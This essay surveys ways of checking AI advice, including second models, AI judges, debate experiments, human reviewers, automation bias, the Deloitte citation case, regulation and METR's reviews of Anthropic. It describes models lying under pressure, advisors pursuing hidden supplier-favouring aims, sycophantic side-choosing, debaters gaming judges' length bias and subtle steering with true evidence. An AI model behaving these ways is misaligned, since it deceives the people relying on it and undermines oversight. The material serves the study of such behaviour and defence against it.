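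Several models may also share a falsehood because their developers trained them not to say certain things. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that prominent open models lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure. One of their tests for a lie is whether the model gives the true answer once they remove the pressure. Models with the same restrictions could all give the same false answer, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal it. In the formula, w and s would both be close to 100% on such topics. The researchers' activation probes, which don't depend on disagreement, did detect the lies. A retailer asking about political risk in a supplier's home country can't run a probe, but she could ask a model from a developer under different rules.

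### Models as judges of other models

Developers and companies often have one model grade another's work, and the grades tend to favour models that resemble the judge. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model did better, with 51% correct against the small Qwen model's 41%.

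Kim and colleagues explain that a judge model marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong when it would have got the question wrong. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favor its own brand. A judge therefore overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones. If the retailer uses a cheap model to check a better advisor, many of the objections will be the cheap model's own mistakes.

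Several AI judges can agree with one another and still be a poor substitute for people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

Walsh reports that the researchers who watched GPT-4 argue with consultants recommend "judge agents", models that continuously criticise other models' output and raise counterpoints. Such a judge would examine advice that nobody had thought to doubt, and it wouldn't get worn down in a long conversation as a consultant might. But the published account describes no test of the idea, and if a judge tended to miss one kind of error, it would do so in every decision it checked. At the rates in the table above, a judge that gave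 its own answer to 1,000 questions a week would also wrongly question 60 sound answers, and staff might start to ignore it.

A company that wants a standing judge could first test one on past decisions with known outcomes, counting how many bad and how many good recommendations the judge objects to, as Bui and Mai did with exam answers. That would show whether the judge is worth the staff time, at least for similar decisions. If the judge has already read about those decisions in its training data or the company's files, it will look better than it is.

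### Making a second opinion more independent

Choosing a model from another developer helps only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, using activation probes to read the models' judgments. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But with one type of probe, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across all pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and the models' individual accuracy accounted for much of the difference. A weak model is therefore a bad choice for a second opinion, even if it comes from a different developer.

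Choosing models that write differently from one another can help a little more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well their responses to the same prompts compressed together. A majority vote among five models chosen to write as differently as possible gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in equally capable groups.

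For the chief executive, giving the second model different documents may help more. If both models read last year's annual report, both will assume that the largest customer is going to renew, even if they were trained differently. The second model needs something the first didn't have, such as the customer's recent announcements or the current contract. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant's answer about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house contradicted the passages it had retrieved. A judge model reviewing the answer flagged the error only when it could read those passages too.

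The question should also be neutral. Asking "My advisor says we should buy this firm. Is that right?" reveals the first answer and invites a sycophantic model to agree. A neutral version is "Which of these four firms, if any, should we buy?" The user should leave out her own preference too, and keep the second model from seeing any emails in which she has expressed it.

It also makes sense to get the fresh answer before any review. The second model can rank the four firms without seeing the memo, then check the memo's figures against the documents in a new conversation. This gives her both a comparison that the first answer hasn't influenced and a check of the details. Withholding the original request from the reviewer seems to matter less. It changed Song's results by three percentage points at most, and he didn't test whether those changes were due to chance.

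She can also ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. Gorbett and colleagues used this technique to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. If a model accepts both "the target's costs per delivery are below the industry average" and "the target's costs per delivery are at or above the industry average", it must be wrong about one of them. In their experiments, both models contradicted themselves on 30% to 78% of the false claims that both accepted. On the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is just as consistent as answering both correctly.

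### Whether a second model would expose a hidden aim

If the advisor's preference for the software supplier comes from its system prompt, another company's model won't have that source of bias toward the firm that uses the supplier's software. The chief executive should ask that model to rank the firms from scratch, because if she asks it to review the memo, it will check twenty sound assumptions and probably approve them.

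Some invented rates show how much she could learn. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that the advisor has a hidden aim. If it does, an unbiased second model ranks a different firm first 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the two still differ 30% of the time, because strategic questions often have more than one defensible answer. After a disagreement, the chance of a hidden aim is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12%

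If the two models agree, her estimate falls to about 1.5%. Agreement and disagreement are both more informative than the advisor's own denial, which left her estimate at about 5%. But even if the models disagree, a hidden aim is still an unlikely explanation.

This calculation fails if the second model has the same aim. The models that favoured Google and Amazon services came from several developers, as did those that recommended the same fashionable strategies whatever the company's circumstances. If both advisors favour the same supplier, they will disagree no more often than two unbiased ones would, so their agreement is no evidence that they are unbiased. An operator whose product lets customers switch between models could also create this problem deliberately, by putting the same instruction in every system prompt. The chief executive would then get a second opinion with the same hidden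 aim as the first. She should therefore ask the second model through a different company's product, and find out whether that company also has a commercial interest in the answer.

If the rankings differ, she can ask both models again in new conversations, leaving out which software each firm uses. If the advisor now ranks the rival first and the second model's ranking stays the same, the software probably explains the difference. That doesn't prove a hidden aim, since an honest advisor might prefer the supplier's software because it works well with the retailer's own systems. But she now has a specific question for the operator and her own technical staff.

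## Having a second AI argue against the first

The chief executive can tell a second model to argue that buying the logistics firm would be a mistake, instead of asking it for its own ranking. The director who has an AI argue against every deal already does this. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more formal version called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. They wanted people to be able to supervise AIs more knowledgeable than themselves.

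### Why an opponent may find what a questioner misses

A retailer questioning an advisor about logistics has to guess which of the advisor's twenty assumptions is weak. A second AI that knows as much as the advisor can look for the weakest one, and it has a reason to point it out because it wins only if the judge rejects the advisor's answer. The judge then has to settle one disputed point, which is easier than checking the whole recommendation. This method depends on refuting a lie being easier than lying convincingly, which may not always be true. If it is true, an AI that wants to win does best by making claims its opponent can't refute.

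Cross-examination in court relies on a similar idea, but a lawyer usually has documents to compare with the testimony, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. An executive questioning an AI in a chat often has no documents to check its answers against and can't threaten it with a penalty. An opposing AI can check the answers if someone gives it the relevant files.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares debate with litigation, where each lawyer tries to win and the court relies on both to bring out the best evidence. Critics of that system say it favours the more skilful or better-funded side and that lawyers distort the facts. Using the same model on both sides evens out skill and resources but doesn't prevent distortion. The experiments test whether two distorted accounts lead a judge to the truth.

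### How the experiments work

Consultancy is the experimental setup closest to an executive questioning one advisor who may be wrong. The researcher takes a question with one right and one wrong answer and randomly assigns an AI one of them to argue for. A judge questions the AI for several rounds and then chooses an answer. Because the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%.

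In a debate, the researcher assigns each of two AIs one of the two answers to defend. Each AI writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, then they reply to each other for several rounds. The judge reads the exchange, sometimes asks questions, and chooses an answer. In most of these experiments, the researchers instruct the AIs to win but don't train them on the results.

### Evidence the judge can't see

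Michael and colleagues used people as debaters to find out how the method might work with very capable AIs. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, and gave them hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the short passages they quoted. Software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could invent one.

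Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported results for AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and then pick the most convincing one. The table shows how often the judges were right in both studies.

| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
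|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges believed them 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which a debate opponent would have quoted. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who caught it 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer. This helps explain why debate made no difference in the second row.

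Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. Judges who could ask questions during a debate were no more accurate than judges who only read it, apparently because the opponent was already raising the points that mattered.

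These results depend heavily on hiding the story from the judge and verifying the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which it was right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

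In another version of consultancy, closer to real advice, the AI chose which answer to defend. The judge was just as likely to believe the AI when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. When a second AI argued against it, the judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting correct ones.

### People with beliefs of their own

Judges in the story experiments started with no opinion, whereas an executive usually has one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two statements and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100. For example, one pair said either that the United States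 banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. (The first is right.)

Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or took part in a consultancy session with one copy, and answered again. They had agreed not to look anything up. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while with consultancy it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no significant change. The percentages translate into these numbers of people:

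| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 41 | 38 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Right at the end | 39 | 53 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57, 73 | 58, 68 |

Debate did better because fewer people gave up right answers. The consultant changed the minds of 41% of the people who started out wrong (16 of 39), slightly more than the 35% in the debate group (19 of 54). But it also talked 44% of the people who started out right into a wrong answer, compared with 11% in the debate group. People who heard from one AI tended to move towards whatever it argued for, and they became 16 points more confident without becoming more accurate. So if an executive feels surer after questioning her advisor, that isn't evidence that the advice is sound.

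The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. In two other groups that also read debates before discussing them, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three groups, which totaled 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

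Carro and colleagues also tested whether participants could apply what they learned from a debate to a related question. After reading about supersonic flight policy, for instance, participants answered a question about an accident involving a supersonic aircraft. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

### Panels of judges

Combining several people's judgments helped more than having them talk. After the experiment, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

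Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this advantage over individuals. If each of three people is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

With p at 59%, the result is about 63%. Weighting the votes by confidence can raise this a little because confident people were right more often. Of those whose confidence was at least 75 after the debate, 74% were right.

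In a separate experiment, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. If three of the retailer's directors read a debate about the acquisition, they would do well to write down their votes and confidence before anyone speaks.

Replacing the directors with AI judges would be riskier. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and a small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models had already learned many of the facts, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them.

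They also gave AI judges opposing beliefs through their system prompts and had them deliberate in panels. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. A panel of identical models may therefore persuade a judge with the right answer to abandon it.

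### When a critic is worth having

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. It reports tests on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed and defended a solution, and a second copy of it acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing. Nothing was hidden from the judge, a weaker model that then decided whether the solution was right. This setup is closer to the chief executive's position than a debate with assigned sides is, because the proposer defends an answer it chose.

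The experiment covered five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points (on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions), mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, because it had started summarising the disagreement instead of working out who was right.

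This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. It does suggest that an executive would be mistaken to treat the critic's objection as just another opinion to weigh against the advisor's. An objection such as "the largest customer has given notice" is a claim she can check with a phone call.

The critic's first statement produced almost all the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts, so an executive short of time could ask for one critique and use the remaining time to check it.

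### Arguments too long to check

In debates about physics problems in 2020, researchers at OpenAI noticed that the wrong side could avoid losing by building an argument with many steps. One of the steps had to be faulty because the conclusion was false. The opponent knew the conclusion was false but couldn't identify the faulty step, and the judge couldn't distinguish the argument from a long argument that was sound. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

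An error can be hard to locate in a recommendation that rests on twenty assumptions. The second AI might have good reason to think that the logistics firm is overpriced without being able to say which assumption about wages, fuel or software is wrong. If the chief executive accepts only objections that identify a specific error, the advisor will win the argument.

One reply, called prover-estimator debate, doesn't require the opponent to find the faulty step. The advisor breaks its argument into steps, and the opponent estimates how likely each one is to be right. The opponent can then object that the advisor's twenty assumptions have only a 36% chance of all being right, even though no single one looks weak. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) summarises the theoretical result that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest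 one. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't overturn its conclusion. Many business cases aren't stable, because a slightly lower revenue forecast can turn a good price into a bad one.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, probably because a quotation could settle most questions about a short story. They recommend letting judges report a probability instead of naming a winner, so that a confusing debate leaves them unsure rather than confidently wrong. Their own judges were still overconfident after debates between people, and were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

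### Judges with predictable biases

An AI trained to win debates can exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of making a better argument. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw this while training a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers.

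Debate worked as its inventors had hoped when the researchers limited each critique to 150 words or fewer. A model trained without a critic learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores from the judge rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

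Speaking order can also bias a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. The AI judge significantly favoured the second speaker when that debater could read the other's argument before replying in the same round. Having both sides write at once, and swapping the order in which the judge reads their arguments, removes most of this advantage.

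In the same study, models chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. They tended to choose the side the judge would like over the one they had consistently supported beforehand. If the chief executive tells the second AI that she has always wanted a logistics arm and then lets it choose its side, it may agree with her. She should assign it the opposing side and keep her own view out of the instructions.

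The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports the premise that lying is harder. But when another model compared their arguments side by side, it rated the ones that went against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A clear and relevant argument is therefore weak evidence that an AI believes what it is arguing.

Judges also tend to favour what they already believe, and an executive usually knows what her advisor recommends and expects it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. They told participants that the model was usually right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall, presumably because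 it also made them doubt some right answers.

### True evidence that misleads

A debater can also win honestly while influencing what the judge believes about a question outside the debate. Holland and colleagues give the example of an AI arguing that a bridge is unsafe. The claim and all the evidence are true, but the AI picks examples that hint at neglected maintenance as the cause. Its opponent can't refute anything, and the judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe but also comes away with a view about who is to blame.

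In one mathematical model of debate, one AI reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report. The judge rules against a report only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. An AI that shifts every report slightly in the same direction, by less than a quarter of the tolerance, keeps almost the same chance of winning. But the shifts add up over many rounds, and the judge can learn a lot about the hidden topic from them.

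They propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over the last N reports, with a tolerance smaller by a factor of √N. Over 16 reports, the tolerance for the average would be a quarter of that for a single report. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, but a consistent bias remains. The extra checks give the judge more work. The proof covers only this form of steering and does not show how often language models behave this way.

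An executive can look for the same pattern without the mathematics. The advisor that favours a software supplier might win a debate about whether the logistics firm is sound by making only true statements, while taking every favourable example from warehouses that run the supplier's software. Each example would be unobjectionable on its own, but an opponent told to look for a consistent slant across all of them might notice it. No experiment appears to have tested this on business advice.

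### Debating the acquisition

The chief executive could first give a second model the contracts, the accounts and the advisor's memo, and ask it for the strongest case against the purchase in 150 words. She should require a page reference for every factual claim and check each one herself, since the best results came from debates with verified quotations.

This could work very well if the largest customer's notice is in those files. The advisor based its assumption on last year's annual report, and an opponent looking for reasons to reject the deal has a strong incentive to find the notice that contradicts it. If the notice isn't in the files, neither AI can quote it. Two copies of the same model may also share a false belief that neither will dispute, so the claims they agree on still need some of the random checks described earlier.

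An AI with instructions to oppose every deal will produce an objection to every deal, including the good ones. The existence of a counter-argument therefore tells the chief executive nothing, and she has to judge whether it is right. Suppose that each of the advisor's claims has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that she judges debates with the same accuracy whether the claim is right or wrong. If that accuracy is 58%, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a verdict against the advisor raises the chance that the claim is wrong only to

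(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90 × 0.42) ≈ 13%

A verdict in the advisor's favour lowers the chance that it is wrong to about 7%. If the executive's accuracy is 88%, as it was for judges given verified quotations in the story experiments, the chance is 45% after a verdict against the advisor and 1.5% after one in its favour. Those judges were more accurate partly because Khan and colleagues had trained and screened them, and partly because a passage in the story could settle the questions. An executive who reads a debate without checking its evidence is probably closer to 58% accuracy.

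Even that modest figure comes from questions with two possible answers, one of them definitely right. Whether a retailer should own its lorries may have no right answer. In that case, a debate can show her the considerations on each side, but it can't be scored for accuracy.

In the version of the case with the software supplier, she should have the opponent argue for the rival firm instead of merely against the purchase. That would give it a reason to point out that the rival is cheaper or fits the retailer's systems better, the points on which the hidden preference distorted the advice. This could keep her from buying the wrong firm without revealing why the advisor recommended it. The opponent can dispute the advisor's claims about the two firms, but it can't see the advisor's system prompt, so it would be guessing if it accused the advisor of favouring the supplier. As with any second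 opinion, she should use a different company's product for the opponent, in case the same operator has told both AIs to favour the supplier.

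## Review by people outside the conversation

The retailer's finance director, who has never spoken to the advisor, can call the largest customer, visit a warehouse and ask other software suppliers for prices, while an opposing AI can only argue from the files someone gives it. If the chief executive asks him whether to buy the logistics firm, his answer could expose a fault that no question in the chat would reveal.

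That depends on how independent the reviewer is. He should form a view before he reads the advisor's arguments, because a polished memo can persuade a reader much as a chat can. He also needs his own evidence. With only the memo and last year's annual report, he would miss the largest customer's notice. And he has to know enough about logistics to see that a rival firm is missing or that a wage forecast is too low.

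He can meet all these conditions and still be a poor reviewer if he has a stake in the answer. His bonus may depend on growth, or he may not want to contradict a chief executive who has always wanted a logistics arm. Finally, he needs the authority to stop or delay the purchase. Executives already report using AI outputs they doubt, so a reviewer who can only add to the chief executive's doubts may not change the decision.

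The first condition conflicts with the need to check the memo, since he can't test twenty assumptions without reading them. He can resolve most of this conflict by ranking the available firms from his own evidence and writing the ranking down before he opens the memo.

### Executives who asked ChatGPT or each other

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half discussed the share with their peers.

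The people who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. The peer group became more cautious and more accurate. Like the ChatGPT users, people who questioned a single AI consultant about scientific developments grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

The experiment covered one company's shares, which limits what it can show about AI advice. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much. If the price had risen even faster over the following month, the more optimistic group might have done better. Peers also have an advantage unrelated to being human, because someone who talks to several of them hears several forecasts, and combining judgments often improves accuracy. A fairer test would let the group using AI consult several models.

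Like the finance director, the peers hadn't been talking to ChatGPT. But they weren't fully independent reviewers either, because they had seen the same price chart and could not veto anyone's forecast.

### Judging before reading the advice

Everyone in that experiment made a forecast before consulting anyone, yet the ChatGPT users still moved in the wrong direction. Writing down a judgment first makes such a shift visible, but other research is needed to tell whether it also helps people resist bad advice.

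Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several methods of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the methods that helped most, so a company that lets its staff choose how to work with an AI may not get the safest one.

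Experts also respond differently depending on whether they judge a case before or after seeing an AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

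A reviewer's general reluctance to agree can lose the retailer money. Suppose 80 of an advisor's 100 recommendations are good, and recording his own view first makes the reviewer ten percentage points less likely to accept any of them. He then rejects two more bad recommendations and eight more good ones, which saves money only if accepting a bad recommendation costs more than four times as much as rejecting a good one. The retailer can avoid much of this loss by treating the finance director's disagreement as a reason to look for more evidence, as it can with a second model's objections.

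Reviewers who see the AI's answer first are less able to catch its errors, even when they are experienced. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

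The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and a near miss on the rating scale counted as an error. Even so, the drop in accuracy is large for people doing their ordinary job. Expertise protected them somewhat, but a retailer that sends the advisor's memo to a logistics expert and asks "Do you agree?" would lose much of the independent judgment it pays the expert for.

### The false references in Deloitte's report

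An outsider caught the fabricated references in the Deloitte report. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the firm in December 2024 to review whether the computer system behind its rules for penalising jobseekers was working as intended. The report cost about $290,000, and the department published it in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works he had reason to doubt and alerted the media.

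Accounting Times reports that Rudge found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. DEWR (2025) released the journalist's enquiry of August 22, which lists examples. Deloitte had attributed a book to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited it on five pages, but she confirmed that it didn't exist. Deloitte also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support principles of software design, although the article argues against imposing too many conditions on welfare. The report also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

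Anyone could have checked these references by searching a library catalogue for the book or asking its supposed author. Rudge's advantage was that he knew the literature well enough to be suspicious and hadn't worked on the report. But he had no power to stop the report, and it was seven weeks old by the time the journalist contacted the department.

Deloitte's own review should have found the same errors earlier. In a letter of apology, the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion", but gave no further explanation (Deloitte, 2025). The reason may be that staff had used AI for tasks that look clerical. In correspondence, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed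 to the errors. The department had approved specific AI tools for analysing computer code, where everyone expected AI to need supervision, but nobody had told it that staff were using AI for citations.

After the errors became public, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called an independent review. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and said its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, since an analysis of computer code can be sound even if its footnotes are wrong. But the reviewer worked for the firm whose fee and reputation were at stake, and the department had just demanded the return of the final instalment of 97,587 Australian dollars. The department might have learned more from an outsider who checked whether each recommendation still had support without the false sources.

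### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long used models that few of their managers understand. US supervisors call independent review of such models "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines this as critical analysis by objective experts. These reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the guidance on April 17, 2026, to replace the 2011 version, known as SR 11-7.

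These requirements match three of the finance director's conditions. Access to evidence is harder when a bank buys a model from a vendor, because the bank may not receive the code, data or methodology. The guidance allows for this but still expects the bank to learn how the model was designed and how it performs. It doesn't include the condition that the reviewer be kept away from the advisor's arguments, presumably because an ordinary risk model produces no arguments.

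One of the supervisors' main tools is comparing a model's output with what later happened. This works for a model that estimates losses on thousands of loans, but a retailer that makes one acquisition every two years would need decades to collect a useful record. By then, the developer would have replaced the advisor's model many times.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. A footnote calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. The guidance also defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, so a memo recommending an acquisition would hardly count even without the footnote. According to KPMG, the supervisors plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank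 just for departing from it.

The definition is a useful standard for a retailer to borrow, but no bank supervisor currently applies it to AI advisors. The guidance also advises judging a review by its rigour rather than by the organisation chart, so a separate risk department that approves every memo without reading it would not qualify.

### What the law asks of people who rely on AI

Birchall reports that 49% of directors surveyed by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. The law only partly determines which decisions those should be.

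Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements resemble effective challenge, except that Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be independent of the people who want to use the answer.

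The high-risk list includes AI used in hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, but not AI that advises on acquisitions. If the retailer bought the logistics firm and used an AI to decide which drivers to dismiss, Article 14 could apply to that system. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date when the rules for these uses would start to apply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

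Company law is more relevant to the acquisition itself. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from outside experts. Directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within an outside expert's competence, and the company must have selected that person with reasonable care. Because the statute refers to a "person", it is doubtful that a board could treat an AI advisor as an outside expert. A board could still rely on a finance director who had used an AI, if it did so in good faith.

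Delaware's courts have also reviewed how carefully a board informed itself. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation. Many companies have since adopted charter provisions that shield directors from paying damages for such carelessness. The case is still a reasonable guide to how a court might judge a board that approved a purchase after a short chat with an AI.

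None of this requires the reviewer to be free of the advisor's influence. A board could satisfy Delaware law by relying in good faith on a competent finance director who had already been persuaded by the memo.

### What outside evaluators can see

A finance director with good evidence might discover that the rival firm is a better buy, but he couldn't find out whether the advisor had ranked it lower because of a hidden aim. A reviewer needs access to the model and its system prompt to determine that, and customers rarely get such access.

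METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had some of this access at Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developer intended). Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

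A customer who heard only that METR agreed would miss most of this. The agreement becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, and it offers little reassurance about smaller harms. The experiment with sponsored books showed that a model doesn't need extraordinary abilities to favour a supplier.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In another case, extra evidence reassured the reviewer. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates AI research, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but evidence from elsewhere changed its view. In both cases, a reviewer who saw only the published document would have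 misjudged the risk or the safeguards.

The October review was limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's report and Anthropic could veto it or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate. Six METR employees now have equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

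Working among Anthropic's staff gives evaluators much better evidence, but it may also lead them to adopt the company's assumptions. Outsiders still can't check most of what the evaluators saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who could read it. In a companion review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

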